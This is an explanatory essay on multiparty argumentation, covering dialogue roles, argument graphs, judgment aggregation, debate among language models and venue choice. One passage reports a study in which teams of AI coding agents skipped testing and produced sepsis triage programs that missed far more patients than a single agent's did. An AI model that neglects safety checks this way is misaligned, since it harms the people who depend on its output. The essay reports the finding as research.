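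Prakken assumes that anybody who is neither a proponent nor an opponent of a topic is a neutral third party. He assigns these roles separately for each topic, so his scheme has room for someone with a third position, which makes a real polylogue possible. If the topics are three plans for the waste, a resident can be the proponent of one and an opponent of the other two.

The word "neutral" is harder to apply to people who have a stake in the outcome but say nothing, such as the company's investors. It is also a poor guide to what third parties do. Dignum and Vreeswijk list mediators and arbitrators among the possible roles, and note that a mediator may make her own proposal after hearing the first arguments. A mediator who was neutral at first may therefore become the author of the plan that everybody is arguing about.

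### Latecomers and people who leave

A two-player dialogue ends when one player leaves. Dignum and Vreeswijk point out that people in a newsgroup probably come and go more often than they stay for a whole discussion, and that an expert may be needed for only a small part of it. Someone must then decide who still counts as a participant when the group asks whether everyone agrees.

Suppose Elena arrives after the rest of the committee has agreed to judge candidates by their published papers. If that agreement binds her, she may already have lost the argument. But if latecomers aren't bound by earlier agreements, any losing group can reopen every settled point by bringing in an ally. Prakken's scheme doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the knowledge nobody may dispute stays fixed throughout the dialogue.

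A fair compromise would hold Elena to the rules about speaking but start her with an empty commitment record. She could then challenge any premise, including those the others had settled. She would have to read the public record first, so that she didn't ask for reasons someone had already given. The others would then spend time answering her mainly when she had a new objection, as they should.

Someone who leaves can no longer defend or retract what she said. If Bruno has adopted Ana's reasons, he can defend them after she goes. If nobody has, the group should treat her claim as undefended rather than refuted, since she may have left for reasons unrelated to the argument. A protocol that counted only the people still in the room would favour whoever could stay longest. At a public hearing, that is usually the company, whose staff are paid to be there.

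### What the players have to share

Richard Sylvan's essay on polylogue divided the rules into linguistic, logical, procedural and commitment rules. Lewiński describes how each kind might change with many players. The players can use different languages if some translate for others, and Sylvan allowed them different logics too. Procedural rules settle who may speak and when. Those in Hamblin's dialogues reminded Sylvan of a court, while a polylogue would need something more like *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American handbook for running meetings. Commitment rules become more complicated because there are more records to maintain.

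Sylvan also warned that a move can be in order and still be fallacious. For example, a chairman can correctly rule that it is Sam's turn to speak without endorsing what Sam says.

What all the players share, which Lewiński calls global common ground, can be much less than what any two of them share. Suppose each player trusts two of three sources:

- The company trusts the geological survey and the rainfall records.
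- Ruth trusts the geological survey and the records of an old mine.
- Sam trusts the rainfall records and the records of the old mine.

Each pair has a source they both trust, so any two of them could hold a good two-party discussion, but there is no source that all three trust. If the company uses the survey to prove to Ruth that the clay is thick enough, Sam can fairly say that it has proved nothing to him.

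The company can use the survey to argue with Ruth and the rainfall records to argue with Sam, if both support its conclusion. It could make neither argument if the protocol admitted only premises that everyone shares. But admitting any premise that two players share would bind the third to one she doubts. The sensible rule is to admit premises that only two players share and record which player each argument is for.

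### Deliberating in eight stages

A persuasion protocol starts with a claim, so somebody has to defend it from the beginning. In 2007 McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, presented what they describe as the first formal framework for deliberation, in which two or more participants try to agree on what to do. *39, The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2008), a blogger's notes on the paper, lists its eight stages. A meeting about nuclear waste might go through them like this:

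| Stage | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Open | Someone asks what should happen to the waste, and others join the discussion |
| Inform | They say what they know, what they want and what limits any plan must respect |
| Propose | They suggest burying it here, burying it elsewhere or leaving it where it is |
| Consider | They compare the plans from different points of view |
| Revise | They change a plan, or change their minds about what they want from one |
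| Recommend | Someone recommends a plan, and the others respond |
| Confirm | They confirm what they have accepted |
| Close | The discussion ends |

The protocol also distinguishes six kinds of sentence: actions, goals, constraints, perspectives, facts and evaluations. The difference between a goal and a constraint matters in discussions of safety. If "the store must not leak" is a constraint, it rules out every plan that would let the store leak, but if it is a goal, people can weigh it against the cost. The company and the residents may both say that safety comes first when one means a constraint and the other a goal. They are more likely to discover this in the Inform stage, before anyone has a plan to defend.

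Deliberation suits open questions much better than persuasion does, because participants can make several proposals before anyone tries to refute one. It is less suited to a party that has already committed to a plan. For example, a company that bought the land three years ago and already has drawings may go through the Open and Inform stages without deliberating.

The stages also do not determine who has to answer. If each of twenty residents suggests a plan, the group still has to decide who should examine which one, and whether a plan that nobody discussed counts as rejected.

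### Arguments as a graph

An argument graph is a diagram in which points are arguments and arrows show which argument attacks which. It is written as a pair ⟨*A*, *R*⟩, where *A* is the set of arguments and *R* is the set of attacks. Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist, introduced the standard version in 1995. It leaves out what the arguments say and who put them forward, so it can represent a dispute among any number of people.

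We can then ask which arguments survive. On the most cautious of the usual rules, we first accept every argument that has no attacker. We reject whatever those arguments attack. Then we accept any argument whose attackers we have all rejected, and continue until nothing changes. The accepted arguments make up the *grounded extension*. In symbols, for any set of arguments *S*, let

*F*(*S*) = {*x* : for every *y* that attacks *x*, some *z* in *S* attacks *y*}.

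The grounded extension is the smallest set *S* for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. With finitely many arguments, we can find it by starting from the empty set and applying *F* repeatedly.

Paul and Olga's dispute about his airbag forms a small graph. Olga's newspaper reports attack Paul's airbag argument, and his remark that newspapers are unreliable attacks the reports. The remark has no attacker, so we accept it, reject the reports and accept the airbag argument. Then Olga mentions the car's high speed. This new argument attacks the airbag argument and has no attacker, so we now reject the airbag argument, even though Paul was right about newspapers.

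If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either, we have no unattacked argument to start from, so we accept neither. This is a reasonable way to treat a standoff, but it means an argument can fail without anyone having refuted it.

### Three players and one board

People can also disagree about the arrows. Two players may both know that a gauge was broken, but only one may think this defeats the evidence about water. *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion* (Bonzon and Maudet, 2011) presents a protocol for such cases. All the players know the same arguments and are debating whether to accept one of these arguments, the *issue*, but each player has a private graph. Players form one group, PRO, if the issue is accepted in their own graph, and the rest form another, CON.

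The two groups argue on a shared board, which at first shows only the issue. CON moves first, and then they alternate. A move either adds an attack that the player believes in or denies an attack on the board that she doesn't believe in. It must also be *relevant*, meaning it changes whether the issue survives. No player may make the same move twice. Members of a group don't consult each other, and if several have a relevant move, a central authority can take the first. The debate ends when the group whose turn it is has no relevant move.

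Each attack on the board has a weight:

α = (players who have asserted it) − (players who have denied it).

It counts only if α > 0, so a tie removes it.

Here is a small example with Ruth, Sam and the company. They know four arguments:

- **Safe:** the waste store is safe. This is the issue.
- **Cracks:** the clay around the store will dry out and crack.
- **Water:** water seeps into the clay every spring.
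- **Gauge:** the gauge that recorded the seepage was broken.

They disagree about which argument defeats which:

| Attack | Ruth | Sam | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks → Safe | Yes | No | No |
| Water → Safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Water → Cracks | No | No | Yes |
| Gauge → Water | Yes | No | Yes |

Ruth thinks the store is unsafe because of the cracks. Sam thinks it is unsafe because of the water, which he has seen, so he doesn't care about the gauge. The company agrees that water would make the store unsafe, but thinks the broken gauge removes that worry. Ruth and Sam are therefore CON, and the company is PRO.

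Suppose Ruth starts by saying that the clay will crack, which defeats Safe. The company replies that the clay can't dry out if water seeps into it every spring, so Safe is no longer defeated. It is now CON's turn, and both Ruth and Sam have something relevant to say.

If Ruth moves first, she can defend her point about cracks by saying the gauge was broken. This defeats Water and restores Cracks, so Safe is defeated. The company then denies that cracks would make the store unsafe. One player has asserted that attack and one has denied it, so it is removed and Safe is restored. Sam would like to bring up the water, but Ruth's remark about the gauge has already defeated that argument. Disputing her remark wouldn't change the result either, because Water isn't attacking Safe on the board. CON has no relevant move, and the company wins.

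If Sam speaks first, he says that the water makes the store unsafe. Water now attacks both Safe and Cracks. The company could mention the gauge, but this would defeat Water and bring back Cracks, which would defeat Safe. It could deny that the cracks matter, but Water would still defeat Safe. No single move saves Safe, so the company loses.

The two versions have the same players, beliefs and first two moves, and differ only in who was quicker to make the third move.

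Relaxing the rule that each move has to change the result by itself wouldn't change the outcome in either version. Sam needed two steps, which people at a real hearing could combine in one objection. Suppose he could raise the water and dispute the point about the gauge in a single move. The company could then assert, as Ruth did, that the gauge disposes of the water. That would make it two against one, and Safe would survive. In the other version, suppose the company could mention the gauge and dismiss the cracks in a single move. Sam would then dispute the point about the gauge, and the resulting tie would leave the company with nothing more to say.

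It matters most whether Ruth has said aloud that she agrees with the company about the gauge. She has a reason to say so only while she is defending her point about cracks. If Sam speaks before she does, she can help her side by staying quiet. In one of Bonzon and Maudet's examples, a player likewise withholds an attack that she accepts, because it would help the other group. Ruth's silence does not mean that she agrees with what her ally says. Asking all three players for their complete graphs at the start would prevent her from staying silent, but it would require a rule for combining the graphs.

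The company also made a questionable move when it used the spring water to answer Ruth, since it thinks the broken gauge invalidates the evidence for that water. The protocol allows this because a player needs to believe only that one argument *would* defeat another. At a real hearing, Ruth could ask the company whether it accepts that water gets in. Either answer would be awkward for the company, but the board has no commitment records in which to enter it.

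Bonzon and Maudet also considered letting players repeat an ally's point to give it more weight. Dignum and Vreeswijk had thought that repetition might usefully show support. Bonzon and Maudet proved that it never gives a group a result it couldn't have reached otherwise, and that it can do harm. In their six-player example, two members of a group back an attack that the group later needs to remove, but by then the attack has too much weight to remove. They add that repetition may still be useful in practice, because people may be impressed by a large majority and turn to other points.

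Bonzon and Maudet make the strict assumptions that all players care about the same argument and know all the other arguments in advance. Everyone is therefore for or against, and by Lewiński's definition even a debate with a hundred players would have only two parties. Bonzon and Maudet accept that players with different issues wouldn't divide so neatly into two groups. In the later *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022), players can learn new arguments from each other. *Empirical Evaluation of Strategies for Multiparty Argumentative Debates*, by Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues, studies players who look for the smallest set of changes that would give them the result they want. This approach would have helped Sam see that he needed two changes.

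Even in a dispute with only two sides, a move can do more than answer one opponent. Ruth's remark about the gauge is a good reply to the company, but it also defeats Sam's best argument. An analyst who studied only her exchange with the company would see nothing wrong with the remark.

### A duty that belongs to everyone

According to Dignum and Vreeswijk, a request can lead the person addressed to intend to act, while leading someone who overhears it to drop the same intention. If the chairman asks Sam to find out about the gauge, Ruth, who overhears, can stop worrying about it. This is efficient as long as Sam does what he was asked. But if the chairman says only that somebody should find out, Sam and Ruth may each leave it to the other.

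In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents. They gave the same programming task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. They repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

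In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, and even with no unnecessary treatment the average cost would be

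(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap on that task was 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

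Srinivasan and colleagues then had one of the five models, Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and label what the agents did. With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24.1 points on this task. When the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 3.9 points. On the news task, these behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers note that they assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap.

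Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably make the teams safer, and neither did having coders review each other's work or report concerns to the manager. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a document about what safety required and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points, for all five models together.

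| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead did very well on the sepsis task but had almost no effect by itself on the news task, so we shouldn't conclude that naming a responsible agent always works. The study also included only Claude models.

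The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues bears most directly on what happens inside one party. The agents all worked towards the same goals and had no rival positions to defend, so they weren't having a polylogue. They were more like a company whose eight engineers can each answer questions about one part of a waste store, but not about the whole. If Sam asks how the drains will affect the clay, the drainage engineer and the clay engineer may each think the question is for the other. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite older research on human bystanders and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, so the idea that people in groups leave things to each other doesn't depend on their experiment.

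A dispute may produce more checking than a friendly team would, because Sam doesn't want to leave the checking to a company he distrusts. But Ruth and Sam might each leave a question for the other to check, and forty residents might do so more easily. The remedy also needs to change, because nobody at a hearing has the safety lead's authority to alter anyone's work. If the company named its own employee to decide which objections mattered, the residents would rightly complain. The chairman could instead name one person to answer each objection, and let the resident who raised it say whether the answer dealt with it.

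## How an argument among many reaches a result

The two-party model's sixth assumption is that an argument ends when one side gives way. With three parties, each can defeat one opponent and lose to the other.

In the budget debate, the left defeats the government and the government defeats the right. Lewiński then asks us to imagine that the right defeats the left in a direct exchange. If we write > for "defeats", the result is

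left > government > right > left.

He compares this to a chess tournament in which White beats Black, Black beats Yellow and Yellow beats White. We know who played better in each game, but not who is the best player.

Lewiński asks whether the winner of such an argument should have to defeat one opponent or all of them. Neither rule picks a single winner here, because each of the three parties has defeated one opponent and lost to the other. Such cycles are not a remote possibility. If each pair debates once and every debate has a winner, two of the 2³ = 8 possible sets of results are cycles.

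We could make each loser retract and leave the argument, but then the outcome would depend on the order of the debates. If the left and the government debate first, the left wins and then loses to the right. If the government and the right debate first, the government wins and then loses to the left. In both cases, the party that sits out the first debate wins overall, so a chairman who knew the parties' strengths could pick the winner by setting the order.

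The result also depends on what "defeats" means. If each party has shown that its victim's budget is unacceptable, all three budgets are unacceptable, which is possible because they are contraries. The argument has then reached a good result, which is that the government needs a fourth budget. But perhaps each party has shown only that its own budget is *better* than its victim's by some standard. The left's budget might be fairer than the government's, the government's might protect more jobs than the right's, and the right's might reassure lenders more than the left's. All three claims can be true together. To choose a budget, somebody still has to decide how much fairness, jobs and lenders matter, because the three victories don't settle that.

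### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found a similar cycle in voting. Suppose three members of a town council rank the plans for the nuclear waste:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Bury it here | Bury it elsewhere | Leave it |
| Member 2 | Bury it elsewhere | Leave it | Bury it here |
| Member 3 | Leave it | Bury it here | Bury it elsewhere |

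Members 1 and 3 prefer "here" to "elsewhere", members 1 and 2 prefer "elsewhere" to "leave it", and members 2 and 3 prefer "leave it" to "here". Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The two cycles look alike but have different causes. Condorcet's depends on how many people prefer each option, and Lewiński's on who could answer whose objections. One can occur without the other, as is probably the case in the budget debate. The government's budget lies between the other two, so if everyone prefers the budget closer to their own, the left prefers the government's budget to the right's, and the right prefers it to the left's. As long as no party has a majority by itself, the government's budget beats each of the others in a vote, even if the arguments form a cycle.

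So a vote can end a dispute that argument has left unresolved, though the government would win this one only because its position is between the others.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting can also go wrong when people vote on reasons as well as conclusions. Suppose three reviewers have to judge whether a system is safe. They agree that it is safe if and only if both its tests and its safeguards are adequate.

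| | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Is the system safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Every reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a result known as the *discursive dilemma*. Caminada and Pigozzi (2011), in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, trace the modern discussion to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who imagined judges deciding whether someone was liable for breaking a contract. Grossi, in a tutorial, also credits a 1921 work by Vacca.

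The dilemma needs at least three connected statements. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if everyone is consistent, two majority verdicts can't contradict each other. But three majorities may have no member in common. Here reviewers 1 and 2 accept the tests, 1 and 3 accept the safeguards, and 2 and 3 reject the system. Nobody belongs to all three majorities, so nobody had to notice that the verdicts conflict. Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, since any two of its majority preferences are consistent but all three together are not. *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) presents the field as a companion to voting theory that deals with opinions on connected statements instead of preferences.

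The reviewers could vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. They would then call the system safe, although two of the three think it isn't. Or they could vote only on the conclusion and call the system unsafe. But then they couldn't tell the developer what to fix, because a majority thinks the tests are fine and a majority thinks the safeguards are fine. Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre observe in *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation* that voting only on the conclusion leaves the premises unsettled.

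Voting on premises gets riskier as the number of premises grows, and a real safety case may have dozens. If there is a third requirement, that the staff have adequate training, and each reviewer rejects a different one of the three, then every premise passes by two votes to one. The group calls the system safe even though all three reviewers think it is unsafe.

On the other hand, voting on premises makes good use of what each reviewer knows. Suppose each has an 80% chance of judging each premise correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If one person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

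3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which is about 90% when *p* is 0.8. The two methods then have these chances of calling the system safe:

| What is true | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests and safeguards are adequate | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of them is adequate | 9% | 7% |
| Neither is adequate | 1% | 0.5% |

Reviewers who vote on the premises approve more safe systems and also more unsafe ones. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to reject a safe one, and the developer and the residents are unlikely to agree about that. If the reviewers all have the same blind spot, their mistakes aren't independent and neither method will help much.

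Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining verdicts can meet four conditions at once. In Caminada and Pigozzi's summary, the method must work for any consistent set of individual verdicts, always give a complete and consistent group verdict, and count everyone equally. It must also decide every statement by the same rule, looking only at the verdicts on that statement. Voting on the premises breaks this last condition because it ignores the reviewers' verdicts on the conclusion, while voting on the conclusion does not give a complete group verdict.

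### One graph, several verdicts

An argument graph can also represent the reviewers' disagreement. "The tests are adequate" and "The tests are inadequate" attack each other, and so do the two corresponding claims about safeguards. Each claim of inadequacy also attacks "The system is safe". The reviewers all accept this graph, but each resolves the two conflicts differently.

Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé studied this situation in 2010. Their agents share a graph, and each agent labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. An agent may accept an argument only if it rejects all the argument's attackers, and may reject one only if it accepts at least one attacker. All three reviewers obey these rules, but the group can break them by voting on one argument at a time. In this case it rejects both claims of inadequacy and also rejects "The system is safe", even though that argument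 then has no accepted attacker. Rahwan and Tohmé showed that the problem is not limited to this way of voting, and that restricting which disagreements may arise can prevent it.

Caminada and Pigozzi think a group's verdicts should be more than consistent. In their example, three European leaders agree to nationalise a failing bank if, and only if, its survival is critical and nationalisation is legal. Jean-Claude thinks both conditions are met, while each of the other two rejects at least one. The majority verdicts can then be consistent and go against nationalisation. Jean-Claude would have to defend a decision he thinks is wrong, and Caminada and Pigozzi don't think he should change his mind merely because his colleagues are as intelligent and impartial as he is.

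They therefore want a group verdict to be *compatible* with its members' verdicts, so that each member can defend it without arguing against his own beliefs. They offer three methods that achieve this. The most cautious accepts an argument only if everyone accepts it, rejects one only if everyone rejects it, and leaves the rest undecided. It then withdraws any verdict that has lost its support, and repeats this until the remaining verdicts obey the rules. This always produces a single, consistent result.

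For our three reviewers, this method leaves every argument undecided, since at least one reviewer supports each argument and at least one opposes it. This result accurately reflects their views, but it seems useless to a regulator who has to decide. It is more useful when the developer has the burden of proof, because "undecided" then means that the developer hasn't established the safety claim, and the regulator can refuse the licence without saying that the system is dangerous.

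### Several graphs

People may also disagree about the arrows. Ruth, Sam and the waste company each trusted two of three sources: the geological survey, the rainfall records and the records of an old mine. Suppose they had these reasons:

| Attack | Ruth | Sam | Company | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The survey discredits the rainfall records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The rainfall records discredit the mine records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
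| The mine records discredit the survey | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ruth trusts the survey because nothing attacks it in her graph. The survey discredits the rainfall records, which are the only source attacking the mine records, so she trusts the mine records too. The other two members of the group reason in the same way. But the majority accepts all three attacks, which form a cycle, so the group can't trust any of the sources.

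If they vote on the sources instead, each source gets two votes out of three, so the group trusts all of them, even though a majority thinks each one discredits another. The same three people, with the same evidence, can therefore accept every source or none, depending on what they vote on.

Chen and Endriss (2019), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, asked which points of agreement survive when a group combines its members' graphs. They assumed that everyone knows the same arguments. They mostly considered methods that keep every attack all members accept, add none that nobody accepts, and decide each attack by looking only at who accepts it. Some of their results are:

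| What all the members agree on | Which methods always preserve it |
|---|---|
| The arguments in some set don't attack each other | Any method that adds no attacks of its own |
| The arguments in some set don't attack each other and answer every outside attack | Only counting an attack whenever at least one member accepts it |
| At least one argument has no attacker | Only methods that give somebody a veto over attacks |
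| A particular argument survives | Only copying one member's graph |

The second and fourth results require at least four arguments. The second also requires a method that counts everyone equally and never drops an attack because it gained support. The third requires at least as many arguments as people, and a method that treats all attacks alike.

The last result means that a group can fail to reach a conclusion that all its members accept. Suppose three engineers all think the waste store is safe. They agree that seeping water would make it unsafe, but each dismisses the evidence of water for a different reason. One thinks the gauge was broken, another that somebody misread it, and the third that the reading came from a different site. In a majority vote, the objection about water passes unanimously, while each reason for dismissing it fails by two votes to one. The group's graph therefore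 contains the objection but no reply to it, and the group concludes that the store is unsafe.

Counting every attack that anybody accepts would fix this case but cause trouble in others. Suppose Ruth thinks water would make the store unsafe, but dismisses the evidence of water because she thinks the gauge is broken. Sam knows that somebody repaired the gauge, but thinks water is harmless, so both think the store is safe. If we count both people's attacks, the repair defeats the objection about the gauge, so the evidence of water stands and defeats the safety claim.

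This second result is easier to defend than the first. Ruth might change her mind if she learned about the repair, and Sam might change his if he learned why she worries about water. The combined graph could reveal a danger that neither had seen, or it could join two mistakes. They would have to talk to each other to find out which.

Chen and Endriss stress that their results cover only methods that decide one attack at a time. Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues had taken a different approach in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (2007), where agents may know different arguments as well as disagree about attacks. They found that voting on the arguments each agent accepts was inadequate, and proposed a general framework for merging the graphs themselves. The merged graph should be as close as possible to all the agents' graphs, where the distance between two graphs might be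 the number of attacks on which they differ.

For Ruth, Sam and the company, the closest graph is the cycle, which differs from each party's graph by one arrow, for a total distance of three. This approach also lets us require in advance that the result have a certain property, such as having no cycles. The smallest total distance is then four, and only Ruth's, Sam's and the company's own graphs achieve it. The best available compromise is therefore for two of them to give in, but the method doesn't determine which two.

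Finding the closest graph is also hard for a computer when there are many arguments. With only ten arguments, there are 90 possible arrows and so 2⁹⁰ possible graphs.

### What discussion adds to a vote

All these methods take people's verdicts as fixed. In a discussion, people can change their verdicts, and one change by one reviewer is enough to resolve the dilemma. If reviewer 2 convinces reviewer 3 that the safeguards are inadequate, the majority rejects the safeguards and the system, and the developer knows what to fix. If reviewer 1 instead convinces reviewer 2 that the safeguards are adequate, the majority accepts both premises and the conclusion. Both discussions end in consistent verdicts but reach opposite conclusions, so consistency is little evidence that a discussion was good. To judge that, we need to know why the reviewer changed her mind.

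A discussion also needn't end. The political theorists Chung and Duggan built formal models of three kinds of democratic deliberation, which they call myopic discussion, constructive discussion and debate. They found that myopic discussion leaves the long-run outcome indeterminate, while the other two are conclusive. Telling people to talk is therefore incomplete advice, because whether they reach a result can depend on the rules they follow.

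Discussion can also make a group less accurate. The 90% figure for a majority of three depended on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If reviewers 2 and 3 adopt reviewer 1's opinion because she is senior, all three votes reflect her judgment alone, which has an 80% chance of being right. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down their verdicts before the discussion and voting again afterwards. A reader can then see which verdicts changed and ask why.

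### Language models that debate before they vote

Researchers have compared votes taken before and after debate among language models. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again, usually for a few rounds. A vote on the last round's answers decides the result. If debate helps, this vote should be right more often than a vote on the first answers.

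Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions, which included arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. In each experiment all five agents ran on the same model. The average scores for two small models were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Five agents that vote without debating | 77% | 72% |
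| The best form of debate, after two rounds | 74% | 70% |
| Debate in which everyone reads everyone, after five rounds | 70% | 68% |

Most of the benefit came from having five answers instead of one. On average, debate made the result slightly worse, and longer debates did more harm than short ones. With Qwen, a group that debated for five rounds did worse than a single agent.

Some individual results differed from the averages. In arithmetic, Qwen's agents scored 99% by voting without debate and 76% after two rounds of debate, so they must have talked one another out of many correct answers. In medicine, debate beat voting by one or two points. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate on the medical questions reached 84%, against 82% for voting. Debate again failed to beat voting when they tried a larger model, with 32 billion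 parameters, on two of the question sets. Even that model is far weaker than the best ones of 2026, so these results may not apply to them.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent keeps a score for each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its score. After each round, it adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it. Suppose an agent starts with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5. It then reads five answers, each of which has a 3/5 chance of being right. On average three of them will be, and its new belief will be

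(3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 3/5.

In a particular debate, the belief may rise or fall, but its expected value doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy indeed barely changed from round to round.

The proof is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. An agent in this model counts the other agents' answers and ignores their reasons, so five answers backed by bad arguments move it five times as far as one backed by a good argument. This describes peer pressure well. The theorem shows that swapping opinions doesn't bring a group closer to the truth on average, and the flat scores suggest that these models did little more than swap opinions. The theorem doesn't show that giving reasons is useless among people or models who can tell a good reason from a bad one.

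A further experiment by Choi and colleagues supports this reading. Agents that had given the right answer could no longer change it, while agents with wrong answers still could. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, compared with 77% for voting. So debate works if participants give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. But the researchers needed the answer key to decide which answers to lock. When they used the majority's answer in place of the key, debate improved to about 76%, still just short of voting without debate.

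Experimenters can also remove the agents' reasons before a vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, a 2025 paper on how debating models decide, one prompt has a model extract each agent's final solution and delete its explanations and any statements of agreement or disagreement. The prompt for a simple vote then lists only the solutions and asks each agent for a number, which makes the votes easy to count. This would be a poor procedure for a safety claim, because if three reviewers vote "unsafe" for three different reasons, the developer can learn much more from those reasons than from the count.

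Nearly all these tests have an answer key. The task in *Debate or Vote* that comes closest to a matter of opinion is based on human preferences between replies, and every method scored close to chance on it. Voting scored 49% with Qwen and 50% with Llama, and the best debates scored 51% and 54%.

In most disputes about safety, the parties can't check who is right when they need to know. If a waste store leaks in two hundred years, people will learn that the safety claim was false, but too late to use the answer. A vote isn't reliable just because many people take part. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough majority vote will almost certainly give the right answer if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other answer. But if voters are more likely to choose a particular wrong answer, perhaps because they all trust the same faulty survey, adding voters makes the mistake more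 likely.

Some of the premises can be checked, however. Somebody can open the gauge to see whether it is broken, or repeat a test and compare the results. By comparing its conclusions on such questions with the answers, a group can learn whether its discussions tend to correct mistakes or spread them, and which of its members change their minds for good reasons. It can't check its conclusions about how much risk the residents should accept in the same way, because inspecting the gauge won't settle that question.

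## The same claim argued in several places

The three reviewers who voted on a system's safety all answered the same list of questions, which fits the two-party model's fifth assumption, that an argument happens in one place with fixed rules. But a company with a real safety claim may have to defend it to a regulator in writing, to judges at a hearing and to residents in a school hall. A reply that satisfies the regulator may be useless at the hearing.

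### Disagreement space

Aakhus and Lewiński approach this problem through disagreement space, the range of things in an argument that someone could question. The argumentation theorist Sally Jackson proposed the idea in 1992 and developed it the next year in a book with van Eemeren and others.

Suppose a waste company announces that it will monitor its store for fifty years. A resident can dispute what the company said by asking whether the company will still exist in fifty years. She can dispute an assumption behind it, such as that monitoring a store is enough to stop a leak. Or she can dispute the apparent implication that the store will need no monitoring after fifty years. The company never said this, but she can fairly ask it to defend or disown the claim. Jackson called such a claim a *virtual standpoint*.

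People can object to actions as well as claims. Running a motorway past a house doesn't assert anything, but once the owner complains about the noise, the people in charge of it have something to defend. On this view, an argument begins when somebody objects, and any number of people can object.

Aakhus and Lewiński add that people can disagree about where and how to argue. The Greek rhetorician Hermagoras listed this kind of objection among four lines of defence for an accused person, who could say that the trial was in the wrong court or at the wrong time. He put it last, and the historian George Kennedy thought Hermagoras regarded it as a last resort and a bit petty. The objection is less petty when the parties can choose among several settings and the choice affects who can speak.

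A venue, in Aakhus and Lewiński's sense, can be a building, a meeting, an exchange of letters or a newspaper, as long as people come together in it to argue and it has its own rules about who may take part. A party can look for the venue that suits it best, which political scientists call "venue shopping". Shell did something like this when it answered its critics in paid advertisements. A party can also try to change the rules of an existing venue. Their example is an industry representative who worked with government to set up a site on which the industry controls the official information about itself. Or a party can create a new venue, as a company does when it hosts a public discussion on its own server.

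Choosing a favourable venue is not a fallacy in itself. A resident does it when she goes to court because the company ignores her letters. The choice becomes objectionable when it keeps out people who have something to say, or lets a party speak where nobody can answer.

### Who said what about the oil trains, and where

Aakhus and Lewiński's method is to ask who said what, and where. They apply it to the *New York Times* article about oil trains that followed the fire at Casselton, North Dakota. American railways carried 9,500 carloads of crude oil in 2008 and about 400,000 in 2013. In July 2013 an oil train in Quebec had killed 47 people. The article, by Clifford Krauss and Jad Mouawad, appeared on January 25, 2014, and its main speakers held these positions:

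| Player | Position |
|---|---|
| Railway Supply Institute, for the owners of freight cars | The existing tank cars already protect well; make minor changes over ten years |
| Association of American Railroads | Refit the 92,000 cars that carry flammable liquids, or phase them out |
| National Transportation Safety Board | The cars are unsuited to flammable cargo; regulators should improve the standards quickly |
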